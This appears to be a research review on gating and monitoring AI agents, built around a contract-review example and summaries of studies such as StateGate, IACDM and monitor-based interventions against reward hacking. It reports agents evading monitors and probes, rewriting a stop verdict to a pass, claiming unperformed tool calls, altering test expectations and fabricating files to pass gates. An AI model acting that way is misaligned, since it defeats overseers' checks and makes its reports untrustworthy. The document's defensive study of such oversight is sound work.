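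Between 27% and 78% of the apparent successes were corrupt. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on ordinary success but scored lower once the gate applied. Mistral-Large-3 often made up flight details or miscalculated refunds, while most of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations concerned company policy. GPT-5 repeatedly promised to carry out an action the customer had confirmed, but never made the tool call.

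When a task succeeded without the agent making the promised call, the benchmark was sometimes at fault. The simulated customer occasionally confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act, but the database happened to match the expected state anyway. The gate exposed these accidental successes but counted them against the agent.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged as corrupt and confirmed 94–95% of them for each agent. Some of the unconfirmed cases were differences in wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". The check covered only flagged cases, so any violations the judge missed would raise the true share of corrupt successes. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents judged, which may have raised its own score.

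The gate treats every violation as equally serious, so an unanswered side question and an invented refund both reduce the score to 0. That is defensible for deciding whether an agent is fit to handle payments, but it makes the gated scores hard to interpret as a measure of harm. The researchers suggest weighting violations by risk.

### Penalising or discarding flagged attempts

A developer can look for signs of cheating instead of requiring proof of good work. A monitor flags suspect attempts, and the developer either penalises them or discards them from training. The table compares these options for four contract reviews with invented scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the first of which the monitor has flagged. Each entry is a review's score relative to the group average.

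| Treatment of the flagged review | Flagged (0.8) | Second (0.6) | Third (0.4) | Fourth (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Gate sets its score to 0 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Penalty of 1.2 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Discard it | no effect | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Gates and penalties teach the policy to avoid whatever the flagged review did, while discarding the review only stops training from reinforcing it. If the flag is a false alarm and the first review was the careful one, discarding it loses a good training example, but a gate or penalty discourages careful work.

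In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared penalties with discarding in a programming environment with a flaw that let a model pass without solving the problem. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model ten times in each setting. A program that passed earned a reward of 3, and code that ran earned another 0.5.

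Their simplest monitor knew the truth but gave the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time. With a penalty of 3 and a model that honestly solves 35% of the problems, the expected rewards are

hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

False alarms reduce the honest model's reward by 0.3 per attempt. Honesty still gets a higher reward than hacking, but the two would be equal if the model solved only 20% of the problems, which was about its success rate before training. Easier problems favor honesty more. On a set where the model initially solved 49% of the problems, 60% of the runs without a monitor ended in hacking, compared with all of them on the hard set.

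Real monitors did worse than this one, even at equal or higher accuracy, because their errors followed patterns. Wong and colleagues tested a language-model judge and a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. With an ordinary penalty, the policies were still hacking at the end of most runs, and they learned to evade both monitors.

Hacking continued when the penalty was half the reward for a correct program or when the monitor seldom raised an alarm. Heavier penalties and more sensitive monitors suppressed hacking better but increased the incentive to evade the monitor instead of solving the task. In the strongest setting, where the penalty rose with the monitor's suspicion score up to twice the reward for a correct program, 40% of runs ended up producing only incorrect programs. Discarding flagged attempts prevented one form of evasion when the monitor was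 a probe, although some of those runs still used hacks the probe missed. Discarding them did not help when the monitor was the judge.

Penalties had worked better in earlier experiments in the same environment, with three runs per setting. With a perfect monitor, both methods kept hacking below 1%. With less accurate monitors, penalties prevented more hacking, while discarding preserved slightly more programming ability. Discarding also shrinks the training data, which is a problem when false alarms are common. In one run, the monitor eventually discarded more than half the attempts, and the hacks it missed then dominated the remaining data.

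Wong and colleagues nevertheless recommend sensitive monitors, which raise more false alarms, combined with stronger judges and easier problems. In a medical chat environment, this combination with a judge made the policy agree with patients' wrong guesses 23 percentage points less often, without hurting performance. In a biography-writing environment, it cut invented facts by 86 points with a judge but only 9 with a probe.

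### Errors in the gate itself

Any error in a gate's condition carries over to the score. Sun and colleagues' gate opened for any change to the program, so a useless change unlocked the same step rewards as a working one. Verma's gate depends on word overlap with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words can fail. Tu and colleagues' problems require proofs, so a language model decides whether the answer is right, and an invalid proof that convinces the model opens the gate.

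Like all-or-nothing scoring, gating increases the gain from deceiving the judge. Suppose accurate risk ratings are worth 0.3 of the contract score and everything else is worth 0.7. Under plain addition, an agent gains 0.3 if the judge accepts its guessed ratings. If the other points count only when the judge accepts the ratings, it gains the full 1.0, and a careful agent whose ratings the judge wrongly rejects loses the same amount. The judges that Advani tested could barely tell false successes from genuine ones, so using one of their verdicts as the gate would give many false successes the full reward.

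The choice of condition therefore matters more than the formula. Requiring the agent to open all 40 contracts is easy to check, but the agent could still guess the ratings. If the condition is that the ratings are correct, the judge has to read the contracts itself.

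## Phase gates enforced outside the agent

A *phase gate* acts while the agent is still working, unlike the gates described so far, which change a score after the work is finished. The developer splits the task into phases, and the agent may begin the next phase only after passing a check. In the contract review, a gate could keep the agent from rating anything until it has saved notes on all 40 contracts.

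The gate works best as a separate program, because an agent can ignore a written rule. In *Introducing Consort*, Hartman (2026) describes three ways to control coding agents: persuade the model with instructions, give it a careful plan and trust it to comply, or use controls that it cannot edit. Hartman's framework, Consort, takes the last approach. A fixed program runs the steps in order, a person approves each decision, and the agent cannot change the tests that judge its code. Hartman writes that "a gate is a control only if it can refuse." Hartman has not yet tested the hypothesis that such control leads to better software.

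### One cycle of request and refusal

Suppose the contract review has three phases: reading, rating and writing. In the reading phase, the agent can open contracts and save notes, and must save one notes file per contract. When the agent reports that it has finished, a program compares the notes folder with the department's list of contracts. The developer allows two retries.

| Request | Agent's claim | Notes files found | Result |
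|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 40 contracts reviewed | 9 | Refusal, with a list of the 31 missing contracts |
| Second | All 40 contracts reviewed | 38 | Refusal, naming contracts 27 and 33 |
| Third | Contract 33 will not open | 39 | Refusal, and the case goes to a person |

The person can supply a working copy of contract 33, or record an exception and let the agent continue with 39 entries. Without a limit on retries, the agent could only get past the gate by inventing notes on a contract it cannot open.

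### Claimed and authoritative state

*StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed design for such a cycle. The design is meant to stop an agent from skipping a required action or claiming a result without evidence. It keeps two records of progress. The agent writes the *claimed state*, its own account of what it has done. Only the control program can write the *authoritative state*, which determines the current phase. A separate validator bases its verdict on the files the agent has produced and disregards the agent's self-assessment.

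The control program starts a fresh agent for each phase and gives it the shared instructions, the instructions for that phase, and only that phase's tools. An agent in the reading phase therefore cannot write the report. If the validator finds something missing, the control program adds a list of the missing items to the prompt and runs the phase again. When the retries run out, it stops the task and issues a failure report.

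| Gate | When it applies | What it checks | Equivalent in the contract review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | At the end of the analysis phase | The number of files produced | Notes exist for all 40 contracts |
| Order | At the start of a phase | The authoritative state | Rating cannot begin before reading has passed |
| Completeness | Before the final verification | An evidence file for each required step | Every high-risk rating has a quoted clause and a reason |

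StateGate also tests its own gates by deliberately corrupting simulated output files and confirming that the matching gate reports an error. This exposes gates that would pass any file.

### Which instructions can become checks

A developer has to decide which written instructions a program can take over. Huang and colleagues use four questions to make this decision. The examples here come from the contract review.

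| Question | An instruction that qualifies | One that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Can a program decide whether it is met? | Save notes on every contract | Write in a balanced tone |
| Does meeting it leave lasting evidence? | Quote the liability clause | Consider how the clauses interact |
| Does it apply across a phase boundary? | Finish reading before rating | Open the annex before the main text |
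| Does the check preserve its whole meaning? | Use only the ratings high, medium and low | Rate unlimited liability as high, since the company has no insurance for it |

The last example fails because it also contains background knowledge the agent needs. An instruction that fails any of the questions stays in the prompt, where the agent may overlook it. The department's most important requirement, that each rating be correct, fails the first question.

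### The StateGate experiment

Huang and colleagues compared StateGate with three baselines on one task, a security audit. An agent could find the target flaw only by completing every phase.

| Set-up | Time | Files prepared | Files analysed | Found the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long prompt | 34.7 min | 6 | 6 | No |
| Phases without checks on output | 55.1 min | 0 | 0 | No |
| Gated phases, but the agent reports its own completion within each | 79.8 min | 25,232 | 19 | No |
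| StateGate | 66.5 min | 178 | 178 | Yes |

The third set-up is the most informative baseline. It made the agent produce a huge number of files, but the agent analysed fewer than one in a thousand of them.

The evidence for StateGate itself is weak. The paper reports one set of figures per set-up and mentions no repeated runs, so the single success could be luck. StateGate also used shorter prompts, fresh agents and restricted tools, and the experiment does not separate their effects from those of the gates. Its 100% coverage is measured against the 178 files it had prepared itself. By that measure, the single long prompt also reached 100%, with six files. A coverage gate is meaningful only if someone other than the agent sets the list of what the agent must cover, as the purchasing department does with its folder of 40 contracts.

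### What the proof guarantees

Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that compliance with mechanical checks is certain, however long the prompt. They define compliance as the probability that a run completes every required transition between phases. If an agent follows each of m written instructions independently, with probabilities q₁ to qₘ, then

compliance with written instructions = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ

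With 20 instructions and a probability of 0.98 for each, compliance is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. For mechanical checks, the formula is

compliance with mechanical checks = (1 − δ)ᵐ

where δ is the probability that a check goes wrong. If δ is 0.01, 20 checks give about 0.82. Compliance is 1 only if δ is 0, so the certainty comes from assuming perfect checks.

A gate with perfect checks guarantees only that no run continues past an unmet condition. It cannot make the agent do the work. If contract 33 never opens, for example, the run stops with the reading phase unfinished.

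The condition is also mechanical. For tasks that mix both kinds of instruction, the paper multiplies the two formulas. If the agent rates all the contracts correctly with probability 0.7, the overall probability of success is 0.7 even with perfect gates around that step. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their system can force an agent to open a file and write an analysis, but that the analysis may still be wrong.

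### How much enforcement adds

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) provide better evidence on enforcement in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* They kept the model and tasks fixed and varied only how the record of progress reached the agent. In simulated projects, a user asked for steps that were sometimes blocked, cancelled or already done. A run succeeded only if the agent carried out every permitted step exactly once and no others. Each figure covers 128 runs.

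| What the agent gets | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist of the steps | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| A direct instruction at each turn | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction and a gate that blocks forbidden steps | 98% | 98% | 95% |

With the smaller model, the gate improved on instructions by 30 percentage points. Its advantage was less certain with the larger model. It was not statistically significant when that model reasoned, or under an alternative scoring rule that allowed an agent to mention a step's code while declining to perform the step.

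The gate's high scores partly follow from its design. A simple program that attempted every requested step would score 99% behind the same gate, so the result mainly measures how accurate the gate's record is. When Zhang and colleagues introduced about two errors per run into that record, success fell from 98% to 41%. When they reworded the users' requests, the system matched about 2% of them to the wrong step, and success fell from 100% to 78%. On another benchmark, the system had to judge from free text whether an action was due. With that judgment enforced, the smaller model scored 55%, compared with 63% without any help.

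Hand-written rules can be wrong too. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, placed four gates in front of an airline agent's actions in τ²-Bench. Success with GPT-4o-mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. Despite the overall gain, an audit against the reference solutions found that one gate mostly blocked correct work. The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its refusals, but the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42.

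### What happens after a refusal

A refusal helps only if the agent can work out what to do next. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether blocking an early finish is enough. Agents had to collect up to 100 distinct items from software projects, or complete up to 20 small edits and checks. One controller blocked the agent from finishing until a verifier had confirmed the required number. Another also tracked progress, filtered out repeated work and steered the agent towards what remained. The table shows success rates for one of two agent designs.

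| Task and model | No gate | Gate on finishing | Gate with progress tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting items, GPT-4.1-mini | 2.8% | 8.3% | 72.2% |
| Collecting items, GPT-5.4 | 30.6% | 47.2% | 69.4% |
| Edits and checks, GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Edits and checks, GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |

With only the gate on finishing, about 87% of GPT-4.1-mini's submissions in the collecting task were repeats. The agent kept working but made little progress. These results support naming the missing parts in a refusal, although the tracking controller also sometimes replaced the agent's next action with a more useful one. GPT-5.4 with a general memory system did about as well at collecting items, so stronger models may need less of this help.

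A gate that blocks an action can still lead to false reports of success if the agent learns of the refusal late. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the smaller model at first learned of a refusal only on the next turn. By then, its replies had already presented 70 of 86 refused actions as completed. When the notice came in the same turn, its replies presented none of the 89 refused actions as completed.

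The program should also enforce limits on retries. Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, used agents to translate a physics program from Fortran to C++. Their software caps the number of model calls and tool calls, and after several failures in a row it instructs the agent to report an obstacle instead of continuing. When limits were stated only in the prompt, loops exceeded them, and one reached 67 iterations against a limit of 30.

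Across 14 experiments, a loop of one author and one reviewer with enforced limits completed about as many files as a larger team of agents, at about a third of the cost per file. The designs differed in more than their limits, so this result cannot be attributed to the limits alone. In this workflow, when an agent reports that it has finished, the loop ends and skips the reviewing agent. However, the workflow cannot advance until the translated code has passed a numerical comparison with the original and a person has recorded approval in a file that agents cannot edit.

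### Fixed order and human approval

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a program that enforces the order of the phases. The agent cannot start a phase until the previous one is recorded as finished, and it cannot end a phase that never started. Some phases also require a receipt showing that the agent handed work to a particular specialist, such as a specification reviewer. If agents changed any files, the phase cannot end without a clean security scan. No argument from the agent can change these rules. However, a receipt proves only that the handover was recorded, not that the specialist did good work.

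The program allows three rounds of automatic repair per phase and then calls in a person. Madatha chose three because earlier research found that a model's debugging becomes much less effective within two or three attempts. Developers can set the limit anywhere from one to five. People must also approve the specification, the design, the version before release and the final merge. If a reviewer rejects the work, it returns to the start of the phase under review and the repair count resets. Rejections can therefore lead to more than three repairs in total, but a person has to authorise each new set.

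The system still depends on the agent to register which requirement each changed file serves and which test covers it. The program can later flag an unregistered file, but it cannot prevent the change. In one trial build with 26 requirements, the final gate blocked the merge because one requirement had code but no registered test.

Madatha's tests show that the program catches violations planted to match its rules, such as a file altered after approval. They do not show whether the gates improve the software, and Madatha has not measured how much time the gates take. The program does not check whether the code is correct.

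### When the agent runs its own gates

Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied the opposite arrangement, in which almost every gate is an instruction that the model carries out. The user approves each stage of the work, a reviewing agent looks for listed defects, and executing agents may change only the files named in their tasks. After each block of tasks, the main agent compares the project folder with an earlier inventory and should stop if it finds a change not declared in any task.

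Abdo and Brom examined the records of nine pieces of work in seven of their own projects, which included software, books and the paper itself. The main agent flagged 11 of 247 checks and stopped the work four times. Six of the 11 came from a program that synchronised files with the cloud, and three from changes that Abdo and Brom had requested or authorised during the work. One came from a verification command, and only one from an executing agent, which had run a syntax check that nobody had requested. The main agent caught that change and stopped the work.

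The main agent also let undeclared changes through. At least three times, it took a new inventory that already included them, so later comparisons could not reveal them. In another case, it recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script altered the wrong row, so the stop remained in the log, but work resumed within four minutes. Human approval also failed once, when the main agent took an ambiguous reply as consent and added four tasks. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved them, but the main agent started them within two minutes.

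In 15 of 20 first reviews, the reviewing agent reported a problem serious enough to block the work, though nobody confirmed how many of these problems were real. Its 111 reports used at least 11.7 million tokens. In the three projects for which at least some of the main agent's transcripts survive, repeat reviews that the workflow did not require used 75.3% of the reviewer's recorded tokens. Some of these were still useful. Of the 30 repeat reviews that followed a report with no blocking problem, six found a blocking problem in the revised document.

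The study did not compare runs with and without gates, so it cannot show how much unwanted work the gates prevented. Abdo and Brom also designed the workflow they studied, and Claude Code analysed logs that it had written itself. The attempted rewrite still clearly shows a design flaw, because the main agent would have had no verdict to change if a program had kept its own log. Abdo and Brom suggest moving the checks into such a program but have not tested this.

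### Effort goes to whatever the gate counts

The agent can't control the verdict of an external gate, but it still chooses how to satisfy the condition. If the gate only checks that 40 notes files exist, the agent can pass by creating 40 empty files. The following invented costs extend the earlier example, in which reading the 31 remaining contracts cost 0.10.

| What the gate requires for each contract | Cheapest way through without reading | Cost | Saving over reading |
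|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Guess the rating | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| A notes file | Guess and save an empty file | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Notes with a sentence that appears in the contract | Open the contract and copy its first sentence | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The file count barely reduces the gain from guessing and diverts some effort into making files. The quotation check nearly halves the gain because the agent has to open every contract, but the agent can still miss the clause on page 31 of contract 27. Training behind either gate would encourage an agent to learn the easiest way to pass it.

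A language model can fill 31 notes files with plausible text in minutes. Huang and colleagues argue that fabricating files takes too much time to be worthwhile, which may be true of the output of a long computation but not of notes like these. Cai and colleagues' verifier avoids the simplest version of this problem, repeated submissions, by counting only distinct, valid items. A program could easily confirm that the 40 notes files are distinct, but to confirm that they are valid it would have to compare each one with the contract.

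## What a gate accepts as evidence

If a gate only counts notes files, an agent can pass it without reading a single contract. Evidence is better the harder it is for the agent to produce without doing the work. The table lists five kinds of evidence for one requirement, that the agent has checked the liability terms of contract 27, starting with the easiest to fake.

| Evidence | What the gate accepts | Cheapest way to supply it without the work |
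|---|---|---|
| The agent's statement | "I checked the liability terms of contract 27" | Write the sentence |
| A file that must exist | A notes file on contract 27 | Write plausible notes based on the title |
| A quoted passage | A sentence that a program finds in the contract | Open the contract and copy any sentence |
| An event observed by a separate process | The file reader's own record that it returned every page | Open every page and ignore the text |
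| An independent repetition | A second reader, given only the contract, reports the same terms | Guess correctly |

The order can change with the details. A quotation that no program compares with the contract is just another statement.

### Files and quotations

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, measured how well gates detect bad files. Their catalogue had 69 automated tasks, each with a gate that the working agent could not edit. They deliberately damaged work that a gate had accepted, then checked whether the gate rejected it. This exposed 47 defects in gates that had already passed review and shipped. One gate accepted a runbook (a set of operating instructions) that had all seven required headings but nothing under them. Another, written to catch invented legal citations, accepted one.

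Some of these gates were *vacuous*, meaning they passed when the thing they were supposed to check was missing. One accepted an empty set of accounts because empty accounts balance. It should first have required the accounts to contain entries.

The repaired gates accepted none of 209 damaged files. When Bhardwaj and colleagues then introduced new types of damage, the same gates accepted 23.3% of the damaged files. A gate's perfect record against known defects is therefore weak evidence that it will catch new ones.

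A program can check that a quotation is genuine much more easily than it can check that the quotation supports a claim. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) stored each claim with the exact passage behind it, the version of the source and the steps that led to the claim. Their program rejected all 144 records they had altered, for example by changing the quotation or the order of events. A separate rule accepted a claim as supported if at least half its words occurred in the passage, and it accepted all 16 claims that the researchers had written to mislead it. Word overlap is a poor test of meaning because "liability is limited" and "liability is not limited" differ by one word.

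On 20 hand-picked cases, the same rule accepted eight of eleven unsupported claims. With added checks for conflicting numbers, names and statements, it accepted none. On a larger set of 384 pairs with independent labels, a rule that looked for conflicts still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) instructs a judge of legal citations to confirm first that the quoted words appear on the cited page, and then that the page supports the specific claim rather than just discussing the same area of law. A sentence from contract 27 about liability insurance could be genuine and on topic without showing whether the contract limits liability.

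*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge called Sauron that checks its own evidence. One model searches the trajectory and the environment and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. A program checks exact values, such as an amount of money, against the source. Another model checks claims that need interpretation, and sees only the claim and the cited passage. Sauron accepts a verdict on a checklist item only if verified claims support it, and lists those claims with the verdict.

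In 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs, Sauron caught 97% of the planted faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. Autorubric's judge, given the full trajectory, caught 84% and flagged 13%. In a separate test, Sauron had an F1 score of 0.96. Removing its access to the trajectory lowered the score by 0.15, while removing the checks on its claims lowered it by only 0.03, so much of its accuracy comes from access to the trajectory. The runs all came from one agent doing personal-assistant tasks, so the figures may not hold for other work.

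### Observed events and repeated checks

If a gate accepts the mention of a tool call as evidence, an agent can invent the call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the tools signs a record of each call, with its inputs, output and time. The model has no access to the signing key, so it cannot produce a valid record of a call that never happened. For contract 27, such a record could prove that the file reader returned page 31, but not that the agent noticed the clause.

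An observed event also supports only a narrow claim. In *Loop Engineering*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an example from MewDesign, which sells an AI design product. Its deployment service once accepted a request to install a new version while the old version was still running. MewDesign now also requires evidence of which version is running and whether it works. A passing test, a successful build and an accepted request each support a different claim, so one can't be used as evidence for another's claim.

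Evidence can also go out of date. In one case at MewDesign, a program changed after a programmer had approved it and tests had been run, and the workflow blocked reuse of both the approval and the test results. Likewise, if the purchasing department replaced contract 27 with an amended version, a record that the agent had read the old one should stop counting as evidence. Pang and colleagues describe one company's experience without a comparison group. Five proposed changes reached the stage where the workflow tied approval to an exact version, and of these, three went on to test releases and two stopped.

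Repeating the check can expose a misreading that a log of opened pages would miss, but only if the second check does not repeat the agent's mistakes. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 engineering programs that agents had submitted as finished but that failed an independent evaluation. In 71 cases (28.5%), the program and the agent's own reference calculations shared an error or an untested assumption. In one of these, the model Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its program's wrong output, and its tests then passed. A second reader of contract 27 should therefore receive the contract and the question, but not the first agent's notes.

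Repetition is also expensive. In Hu and colleagues' system, checking a stored record took about 1.3 milliseconds, while running the work again took 16.9 seconds, about 13,000 times as long. A department could reduce the cost by repeating only a sample. If an agent has read nine of 40 contracts, three contracts chosen at random include at least one unread contract with a probability of

1 − (9 × 8 × 7) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 99%

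If the agent has skipped only two contracts, the probability falls to about 15%. Spot checks are therefore good at catching an agent that skipped most of the contracts, but they are likely to miss a single important one.

### IACDM: from ticked boxes to observed events

*IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) describes gates that at first accepted the weakest evidence and had to be strengthened. IACDM is a method for building software with AI in eight phases, from understanding the problem to a review after the work is done. The phases have 39 exit criteria in total. An agent may request the next phase, but a program outside the model decides whether the agent can proceed.

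In the first versions, the agent ticked the criteria itself and the program checked only the ticks. One phase requires a coverage matrix, a table showing which parts of a design the agent has criticised and from which points of view. Moreira examined records of earlier projects and found that the agents had always marked this criterion as met but had almost never written the matrix. The gate had never required the file to exist, so the agents had not circumvented it.

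Moreira then introduced two stricter types of condition. An *artifact criterion* requires a named file with nontrivial content. It now applies to the architecture document, the coverage matrix and the lessons from the final review, and a refusal includes the missing file's name. A *witness criterion* requires a separate process to have observed an event. For example, the criterion that the tests pass is met only if a process that watches test runs has recorded a pass during the current phase, and the agent has no tool for writing that record.

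The witness criterion did not work at first because the control program read the project's state only at startup and missed any pass that the other process recorded later. The program now rereads the state before every tool call.

Moreira argues that doing the work is now the easiest way to pass the gate. This is plausible for the tests, which an agent must at least run. It is less convincing for the coverage matrix, because a language model can fill in a believable table without examining the design. Moreira acknowledges that a correctly formatted matrix with wrong content would pass.

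Moreira built one version of IACDM for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant whose host program did not let outside processes observe the agent's actions at the time. By Moreira's estimate, this disabled most of the enforcement. The model reported that it had met the criteria and completed the phases, but no independent process could check those reports. Moreira withdrew the version in May 2026.

Another version, for models that run on the user's own computer, also lacked these outside observers. Moreira kept it because its control program could still block the next phase. The difference suggests that a gate can work with limited observation as long as something outside the model can stop the work from proceeding. But Moreira did not run a controlled comparison, so the Copilot case is a single observation.

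### The twelve-project test

Moreira later ran twelve small software projects with one fixed version of the tools, mainly to test whether IACDM's 19 perspectives for criticising a design were redundant. Each perspective found at least one defect that all the others missed, so none was redundant. The projects also tested the gates under realistic conditions.

The witness mechanism failed to register test results in four of the twelve projects, even though the tests had passed. In all four, the agent worked around the gate using real test output and disclosed this without prompting. None of the agents falsified a result, but Moreira notes that the mechanism would not have stopped one that did.

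In all four projects where the mechanism broke down, the official entry for the test criterion correctly showed that the tests had passed but did not mention the breakdown. Anyone who read only the official entries would have concluded that the gate had worked in all twelve projects. The projects' narrative logs revealed the problems.

Moreira identified two design faults. The mechanism tried to interpret a test run's printed output instead of using the exit code, which signals success or failure. It also treated a missing observation as a failed test. After the mechanism recorded a failure, an agent could fix the program, pass every test and still be refused because the mechanism could not read the new result. In some cases the observing process never started, and Moreira could not determine why.

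The evidence about IACDM as a whole is limited. Moreira designed the method, ran the projects and interpreted the results, and a single model generated all the findings. No comparison project ran without the method, so the study cannot show that IACDM improves software. The four gate failures are still informative because they are documented events, whether or not the method works.

### When a gate refuses finished work

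Moreira concludes that making a gate harder to fool without also preventing false refusals produces "stuck agents rather than honest ones". A *false refusal* occurs when the gate rejects work that meets the requirement. The agent has then done the work but can finish only by using an illegitimate workaround. If this happened during training, reinforcement learning would reward the workaround, and the policy might later use it on unfinished work too.

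Suppose contract 27 is a poor scan and the quotation check cannot recognise its text. The agent quotes the liability clause correctly, but the gate rejects the quotation. A better gate would distinguish between a match, a mismatch and unreadable text, so that a person could look at the page when the text is unreadable.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) measured both types of error in simulated customer service.

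| Domain | Wrong outcomes refused | Correct outcomes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 83 of 137 (61%) | 16 of 92 (17%) |
| Airline | 25 of 41 (61%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |

In retail, 16 of the 99 refusals were of correct work. That share would grow if the agent improved and the verifier stayed the same. If 90 of every 100 outcomes were correct, the same error rates would produce about 16 false refusals and only six justified ones, so a gate that is useful for a weak agent can mostly get in the way once the agent improves.

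Designers can easily overlook false refusals. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 checking programs, written by an AI agent, that had rejected valid solutions. Some refused a permitted format, and others refused permitted tools. The agent had tested eight of the programs only on solutions they happened to allow, and the other eight had passed no valid example during development. The researchers chose these programs because they had failed, so the numbers do not measure how common the problem is.

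Human authors also seem to overlook good work that a gate will refuse. Before their larger test, Bhardwaj and colleagues found six gate defects by hand. The gates' documentation had already listed three of the four that let bad work through, but neither of the two that refused good work. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but a plausible reason for the pattern is that authors can list the faults a gate will miss, but usually haven't thought of the valid answers it will wrongly refuse.

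Judges can also be too strict. Sauron's verdicts differed from human labels on 65 of 2,586 checklist items, and in 48 of these cases it applied the item more strictly than the human labelers did. It often failed an item over its literal wording or a single subclause. To find such errors, a developer has to test a gate on finished work in many forms as well as on unfinished work.

### LEDGER: tracing a claim back to the work

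Even when all the evidence exists, a reviewer may struggle to find it in a trajectory of several hundred steps. CM2's checklist items point to evidence in a recorded conversation, but a new report also needs links from its claims to the agent's own work. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that builds these links while the agent works.

LEDGER first copies the messages, tool calls and results into *trace records*, without interpreting them. A language model then groups the records into units of work, such as a command and its output, and groups these into phases such as inspection, execution and validation. Files, tables and plots appear as separate items. Labelled links show that a step used or produced a file, that a test checked a change, or that a result supports a claim.

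A reviewer can then work backwards from a claim. For the claim that liability under contract 27 is unlimited, the path might lead from the report to the agent's notes, then to the tool call that returned page 31. If the agent never opened a contract, no genuine path could lead to its text.

Kim and colleagues evaluated LEDGER with two case studies, both using OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. In the first, the agent analysed hourly air-quality data. Its initial script failed because a software component was missing, so the agent repaired the script. A reviewer could trace the reported daily pattern back through a plot and tables to the repaired script and the source data.

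In the second case, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks, to find a short path through several points in a given order. The agent checked how the library handles missing points only after the first version had passed its tests, and then added a safeguard and another test. The final report recorded one passing run, while the graph showed which test covered which behaviour.

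These cases illustrate how LEDGER works, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether reviewers find more errors or work faster with it. The links are less reliable than the underlying records, because a model decides which result supports which claim. Kim and colleagues treat the graph as an aid to review and keep the original records available. A gate that accepted any claim with a "supports" link would rely on that model's judgment.

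### What a program can check

Programs can check whether something exists, the order of events and the number of items, but they cannot in general decide whether the work is adequate.

| Property | A program can check that | Judgment must decide whether |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There are notes on contract 27 | The notes are accurate |
| Order | The agent opened the contract before rating it | The rating follows from the contract |
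| Count | There are 40 entries, each with a quotation | Each quotation is the relevant one |

StateGate's four questions help developers find instructions that a program can check. Moreira adds that an instruction becomes a mechanical gate only if it concerns form and agents have failed to follow it. For example, whether two reported defects are the same stays a matter of judgment.

Bhardwaj and colleagues are more optimistic about turning judgment into rules. One of their gates accepts an objective as measurable if it has a numeric target, a unit and a deadline. Another accepts prose as readable if its sentences average at most 25 words. They argue that the person writing a rule should exercise judgment once, when writing it, so that others can inspect it. This works well for the objective, but the rule for prose is only a proxy, as they acknowledge, and an agent could satisfy it with short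 sentences that make no sense.

When a task has exact requirements, several simple checks can work well together. Liu removed checks one at a time from the stopping rule for a task that involved looking up and calculating values. The rule accepted all 36 answers with a missing part when it no longer checked that every required part was covered, and all 36 answers with an altered value when it no longer recalculated the values. Removing the check that a cited record exists made no difference, because other checks caught the false references.

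For requirements that no rule captures, a developer can add a judge and accept work only if both the program and the judge pass it. Let α be the share of inadequate work that a gate accepts, and β the share of adequate work that it refuses. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that, on any fixed set of work,

α(program and judge) ≤ α(program)

β(program and judge) ≥ β(program)

When a language-model judge checks only the work that a program has accepted, it can only turn acceptances into refusals. Suppose the program accepts 30 of 100 superficial contract reviews and refuses two of 100 careful ones. The judge then accepts 40% of the superficial reviews that reach it and refuses 10% of the careful ones. Together they accept 12 superficial reviews instead of 30, but refuse about 12 careful ones instead of two. Retries weaken this protection. If an agent submits three superficial reviews and each has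 an independent 12% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.88³ ≈ 32%.

### A passing test may test the wrong thing

Even a mechanical check with a clear result can fail to test the condition a requirement states. Moreira's method therefore counts a requirement as verified only if a test covers exactly that condition. Several tests in the twelve projects did not. Some covered a situation in which the requirement never applied, and others checked a statement that was true whether or not the program worked.

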